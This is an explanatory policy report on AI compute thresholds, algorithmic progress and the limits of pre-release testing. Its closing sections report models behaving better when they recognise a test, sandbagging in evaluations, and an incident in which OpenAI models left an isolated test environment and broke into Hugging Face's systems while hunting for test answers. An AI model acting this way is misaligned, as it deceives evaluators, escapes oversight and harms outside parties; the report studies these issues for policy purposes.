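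In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed combining the two approaches. Its rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The table compares how this proposal and existing laws would apply to four invented developers.

| Developer's largest model and finances | 10^25 alone (EU) | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue (main duties in California, New York and Illinois) | Anthropic's proposal |
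|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million in AI revenue, $300 million in research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion in research | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large company: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion in AI revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Large company: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $5 billion in AI revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

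The research condition closes the gap that lets a rich start-up avoid the states' main duties. But no version covers the last developer, whose small model might be dangerous if it learned from a larger model made elsewhere.

*Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would meet Anthropic's conditions. That is probably too few. Nvidia and ByteDance have also trained models above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and given their size, both probably spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

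### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

These choices became a political argument in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require developers to have outside evaluators assess their models and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, partly because the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence.

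David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the bill would cover too many companies. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that the costs would give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller developers.

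Anthropic's response in October did not settle this point. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, defended the draft and offered to improve parts of it in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino discussed the bill's "risk threshold", but he meant the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe, which Anthropic had taken from California's law.

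The closest thing to a reply on start-ups came two months before the draft leaked, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered earlier complaints that the company wanted rules to protect it from competition. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed down frontier companies and helped smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or spending.

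Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is far below the frontier, though Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run puts the gap closer to 50 times than 100. Whether start-ups would suffer depends mostly on the law's financial conditions. Cimino described the draft as Anthropic's June proposal translated into legal language. If the final law keeps that proposal's conditions, a start-up will be exempt until it earns $500 million a year from AI or spends $1 billion on research. At that point, $5 million for scrutiny would be at most 1% of its AI revenue or 0.5% of its research spending.

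His prediction is harder to dismiss. By Heim and Koessler's low estimate, the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, so almost any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford one. As the industry grows, more companies will meet the financial conditions, and the compute threshold will exclude few of those that train their own models. Still, the rules would cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if most companies there became that large and trained large models. Many instead build products on models made by others.

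Raising the threshold to 10^26 would do little for small start-ups if the financial conditions already exempt them. It would mainly free large companies from duties on their smaller models, including any that had learned dangerous skills from a larger one.

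## How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

The EU agreed on its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Training methods have since improved, so a model trained with that much compute today can do more than one trained with it then. This improvement, which researchers call algorithmic progress, also lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A threshold stays useful for a few years at the low end of that range and for a few months at the high end.

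### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard passages of text. They assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, they therefore replaced the parameters N and the tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

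effective N = N × e^(a × t), effective D = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the results of models left out of the fitting. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months, which means it falls by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

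Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single measure of capability, C, and related it to compute:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures how good a model's methods are. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, since these share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore have kept capability constant while cutting compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k is hard to estimate precisely. Using each of the three Llama generations separately gives yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty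 runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher took the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. The slopes range from about 2× to about 30,000× per year, and some lines are fitted to only two or three models. The median slope is 16× per year. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of which lines to trust is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

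A critic replied that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more inference compute. Both would make progress look faster than it is. Scher's own forecast is a factor of 20 a year, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80% chance of between 2 and 50. Ho also accepts that the 2024 study may have been badly biased, because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Other estimates are near the low end of Ho's range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 and other researchers' estimate of about 3, based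 on falling prices.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10) / log(r) years. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could do with 10^25 FLOP what now requires 10^26.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, pre-training only | 3 times | 2.1 years |
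| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 tests | 6 times | 15 months |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 12 months |
| Scher, median | Catching up with earlier test scores | 16 times | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with earlier test scores | 60 times | 7 months |

The rate of catching up matters most to a regulator, because a threshold fails when a second developer reaches a known ability with less compute than the first. The 2024 study leaves out the gains later developers get from post-training and from copying earlier models, so its figure of 3 times a year is probably too low. Scher's critic agreed on this point. The figure of 60 depends heavily on a few steep trend lines. About 10 times a year is a reasonable guess, and at that rate a threshold would become one-tenth as strict every year.

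All these estimates concern text prediction or average test scores. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall more slowly or faster, for example if developers train models heavily on computer security.

Barnett warns that limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. A chip that sustained 10^14 operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations. If training a model takes 10^26 FLOP now, the compute needed would fall to that level in about nine years at a rate of 3 times less each year, and in about two and a half years at a rate of 60 times less.

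A compute threshold may never go out of date, because most of the measured progress in training efficiency seems to come from a few improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without some of the main inventions of the past decade. Together the inventions improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10, while the usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 is 22,000. The researchers attribute most of the gap to two changes that matter more as compute grows: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

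If this is right, a developer with little compute gains much less from new methods than a large company does, and a low threshold goes out of date more slowly than a high one. But the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to about 10^23. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks explain a large part of the progress.

### Capability that the count misses

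Even an accurate total of training compute can fail to reflect large gains in capability. Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. This adds to the compute total, but capability can improve out of proportion to the added compute.

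The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known example in January 2025. Its DeepSeek-V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 39% on a mathematics competition for American school students and that R1 scored 80%, about the same as OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up 20% of R1's total training compute, which would put the total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

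Its successors have also stayed below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored about 66 on the index that Scher used, compared with about 50 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months earlier.

R1 also gets part of its ability from writing out long chains of reasoning, which takes inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute a developer can save with this and other methods.

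| Technique | Saving in training compute for similar capability |
|---|---|
| Distillation, or similar reuse of an earlier model | Up to about 10 times |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request | About 100 times |
| Using 100,000 to 1 million times as much, for mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

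By these figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if its user spent up to 1,000 times the usual amount on each request. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but someone who needs a single working attack on a valuable target might pay that much.

Distillation also saves compute for every later user. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on the same mathematics competition. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could train a large model, never release it, and sell only a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

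One proposal would set a threshold one-tenth as high for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. It would also convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This conversion would be hard to apply, because a developer can't know before release how much inference compute its customers will buy, and nobody can measure it for a model that people run on their own machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold nor President Biden's revoked order took inference into account.

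Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning compute only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they can distinguish from chance. This is a sensible test for average capability but a poor one for a particular skill, which can improve a great deal with a few per cent more compute.

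The savings in the table overlap with the estimates of algorithmic progress, so multiplying the two would count some gains twice. For example, Scher's figures already include models that learned from larger ones. The techniques also weaken another advantage of compute thresholds. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators have relied on enormous training runs being easy to track and limited to a few companies. If reasoning methods matter more than the size of the run, more companies can produce advanced models, and regulators will have less warning.

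### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds would fail because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, so a number based on today's models is a poor guide to the risks of future ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of Hooker's case for policymakers, adds that developers might design models to stay just below the threshold without making them any safer. Cohere recommends thresholds that change over time, along with measures of risk other than compute. Cohere has an interest in the rules because it develops AI models.

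Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller, because Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Estimating training compute as six times parameters times tokens gives about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Llama 3 therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large reduction for a model released only seven months after Falcon.

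Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter, with tests deciding what happens next. Ansari similarly calls thresholds "a useful pre-screen" that cannot govern what happens after training. A filter doesn't need to measure risk precisely, so many of Hooker's examples don't undermine this use of compute.

A compute threshold goes out of date as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a threshold catches every model with a certain dangerous ability on the day it takes effect, and the compute needed for that ability then falls tenfold a year. Two years later, a developer could build such a model with a hundredth of the threshold amount, and it would not be sent for testing. Hooker's criticism is therefore right if nobody revises the threshold, and the defence of thresholds as a filter for testing holds only if they are revised fast enough. Governments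 have tried revising thresholds before, for computers and for banks.

### Export limits on supercomputers

During the 1990s, the United States required companies to get a licence before exporting powerful computers to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The government worried that these countries would use the computers to design weapons or break codes. The rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the government kept raising the speed above which companies needed a licence.

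| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian export limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. Ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer because the rules restricted its export. The government had already announced higher limits, but a 1997 law made the president wait 180 days after notifying Congress before changing them. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

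Raising the limit did not solve the underlying problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly because a buyer could link several permitted computers to match the power of a forbidden one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different unit.

The government raised the limits between 1995 and 2002 mainly because the computers had become too common to control, though they were no less useful to weapons designers. In 2002 the auditors found that it had not properly assessed how the latest increase would affect national security. AI regulators could make the same mistake. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP doesn't become safer just because many companies can train one, although restricting it may become pointless.

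### The size line for American banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The smaller banks covered by the rules complained that they were meant for much larger banks. Silicon Valley Bank was approaching the threshold in 2015, when its chief executive asked Congress to raise it. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018, but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose fairly light rules for most of those banks.

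Silicon Valley Bank's assets then tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew over $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, when it was still below the $250 billion threshold.

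The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

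Finally, the review blamed the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law and a policy change that had made supervisors less assertive. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more cash and easily sold assets, and in February 2023 it would have been about 17% short of the requirement. According to the review, stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, but they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

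The threshold in the law was only part of the problem, because the Federal Reserve had the power to be stricter with a bank below it and made little use of that power. The European Commission has a similar power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, which will matter only if officials look for such models and act on what they find. A size threshold can also miss the source of danger. The bank was fragile because of its mix of bonds and uninsured deposits, which total assets do not measure.

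### Whether to lower the number or raise it

Greater training efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold. If training a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon once took 10^26 FLOP and later takes only 10^25, a law aimed at that danger has to lower its threshold to match.

One reason to raise the threshold is that society adapts. By the time many developers can build a model that finds software flaws, companies may have already used earlier models to fix the flaws it would find. This argument is much weaker for dangers that are hard to defend against. Software companies can release a fix in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute. A regulator could therefore exempt old models from rules on hacking sooner than from rules on biological weapons.

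Another reason is a shortage of staff. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, about one per staff member, and the number is growing.

These pressures quickly make a compute threshold too high to cover dangerous models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute that developers use for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If a regulator raised its threshold at that rate to keep its workload steady, while the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the ratio between the two would grow 12-fold each year. After two years, a developer could build a model with that ability using less than a hundredth of the threshold. A regulator that raises its threshold this way needs some other way to find dangerous models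 below it.

### Ways to revise a threshold

A law could contain a formula that lowers the threshold automatically. Developers would know the threshold years in advance, and nobody could lobby for a delay. But the rate at which the threshold should fall is too uncertain for a law to depend on. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that fell threefold a year would be about 10^25 after two years. One that fell 60-fold a year would be about 3 × 10^22, close to the compute that OpenAI used for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in 2020.

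According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered any model likely to perform as well on common tests as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This rule would have kept up with new methods without legislators having to estimate how quickly they would improve, but developers would have had to predict their models' scores before training. The legislature replaced this rule with a fixed number, which a state agency was to update from 2027.

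Legislators can instead schedule a review. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year for the EU. Reviewers can consider new evidence that a formula would leave out, but if only the legislature can change the number, it may not act on their recommendations. Congress left the $50 billion threshold for banks unchanged for eight years, then raised it fivefold in one step.

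Delegating the decision to a regulator is faster, and the EU has done this. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that doesn't need a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament or the national governments then have three months to block it, and can extend this to six. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of 1.7 during a six-month wait. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 8 in the same period.

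Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the article sets no formula for the new threshold. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so the Commission can justify moving the threshold either way. Better algorithms support lowering it because they make smaller training runs more dangerous, while better hardware supports raising it because large runs become cheaper and more developers exceed the threshold.

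The best arrangement is probably a fixed compute threshold, a review at least once a year, and a regulator with the power to act on the review. That power would make the regulator an obvious target for lobbying, so it should have to publish the reasons for its decisions, including what it expects to happen with the models it releases from the rules.

### What the European Commission has done

The Commission has kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, including in its July 2025 guidelines, which explain how to count training compute.

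Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments on 18 September about its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also recommended one. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision too. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

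In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The rules became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), with the threshold unchanged. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act during 2026, but not the threshold.

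Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP has both tightened and loosened the law. More models exceed the threshold every month, including some that are no longer advanced, while models like DeepSeek's reach higher scores without exceeding it. Raising it would reduce the workload of the Commission's 36 evaluators, but would leave even more high-scoring models below it. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold in December 2026, the Parliament and the national governments would normally have until March 2027 to object.

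## What can testing show about a finished model?

Once a model exists, testers can examine its abilities directly instead of forecasting them from its training compute. Exam questions are the easiest test to repeat for every new model. Testers can also give the model practical tasks to carry out as an agent, or run trials that measure how much it helps people. These trials come closest to showing what a person could do with the model.

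### Exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

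If the 322 questions are like a random sample of such problems, the 52% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, so chance can't explain the models' lead. It is much less certain that someone who can get good answers to these questions could also do the laboratory work.

### Tasks for agents

METR also gives agents practical tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

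chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a b of 1 completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) used, only 31 would take an expert eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. In another analysis,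 METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves to the results would cut the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In METR's own account, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

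### Trials with people

An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with similar people who don't. The largest one in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 and is described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

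The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

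The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The researchers had planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

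### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do the task, but failure shows only that it did not succeed with the instructions, tools and computing time the testers gave it. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

The measured gap varies widely between tasks. When researchers added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, a version of GPT-3 went from 18% correct to 79%. The small model that Erben and colleagues cite gained 23 percentage points in mathematics after a little further training, and Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A tester can't determine from these figures how much a new model's score on a dangerous task could still rise.

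Trials with people also have an elicitation problem, because participants may use the model badly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. But participants who used the models more did not do clearly better, so more practice might not have helped much.

The models' own mistakes were probably a larger obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the practical work looked like the main barrier.

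The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The figure for the whole group may be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that new trials could find a larger effect.

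A model's abilities can also grow after the test. METR points out that other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A regulator can reduce, but not eliminate, the gap between the abilities a test finds and those the model has later by asking developers to test with good tools, plenty of inference compute and some further training on the task.

### Rare successes

Suppose that testers ask a model to break into a computer system 100 times and it fails every time. If the tries are independent, the 3/n rule from drug trials gives the highest success rate, p, that the testers can't rule out at 95% confidence. The exact figure is:

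p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

Even a rate well below 3% matters if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634, or about 63%

The table shows what an attacker with 1,000 tries could achieve if the model's true success rate were the highest rate consistent with the test results.

| Failed tries in the test | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
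|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

To rule out success by a determined attacker, testers need to make many more attempts than the attacker will. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, turned Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. If its true success rate was 0.5%, a test of 100 attempts would have had a 61% chance of producing no successes.

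Real tries are rarely independent. A model may fail 100 times because it makes the same mistake each time, and a single hint from a user could then turn most of the failures into successes. Trying many different targets and approaches is usually more informative than repeating one. The calculation also does not apply to tasks unlike those in the test.

How much repetition helps an attacker depends on how long each attempt takes and how much the attacker learns from a failure. Someone attacking software can often try thousands of times and see at once whether an attempt has worked, while someone growing a virus may need weeks for each attempt and not know why it failed.

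### From a test score to real harm

Tests on a computer and tests in a laboratory can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, reports that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. In the laboratory trial, access to models from about the same period had no clear effect on the main result.

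Hong and colleagues suggest one reason is that experts write most exam questions and phrase them in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The results of uplift trials don't automatically apply to other situations either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that they depend on who takes part, how long the trial lasts and which tasks the researchers choose, and that people often make decisions without knowing where a study's assumptions stop holding. A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence of how much a model would help a team of trained biologists.

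Tests can also miss harms that appear only in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, warns that a very capable model isn't necessarily high-risk and that a less capable one may still help with a cyberattack.

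A further problem is saturation, which occurs when most models score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Until about 2025, developers could cite poor results on biology questions as evidence that a model would be of little use to someone making a weapon. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer make that argument, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

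Developers and institutes respond by writing harder tests. In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of 100 tasks based on raw results from everyday experiments, including ambiguous images and failed runs. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier tests used charts and pictures that scientists had chosen for publication. Models can reach top scores on new tests too, and METR notes that they beat most biology benchmarks within months.

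METR argues that saturation makes uplift trials necessary. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to developing a good set of questions, but took four people more than a year to set up and run. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and they launched four new frontier models during the trial. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between.

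This would work only if a developer can still strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they appear to be in an evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment on such reasoning by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they introduced it, which suggests that it behaved better when it treated the situation as a test.

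A model's recognition that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its ability. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that sandbagging explains a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results in an uplift trial, though the model may have just been less helpful.

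Developers check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's rate in safety tests with its rate in real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only weakly reassuring.

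Making tests more realistic can make them harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations, in simulations of them and in traditional tests. On three measures of how well the model recognised tests, the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use, while the rates in traditional tests were much higher.

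The most serious dangers are harder to simulate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a paper on testing at the AI Security Institute, notes that many of the relevant situations involve high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. The task alone could therefore give a model good reason to suspect a test, even if the setting is realistic.

### Agents that left their tests

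In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says its models were taking a hacking test and looking for the answers. Both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems.

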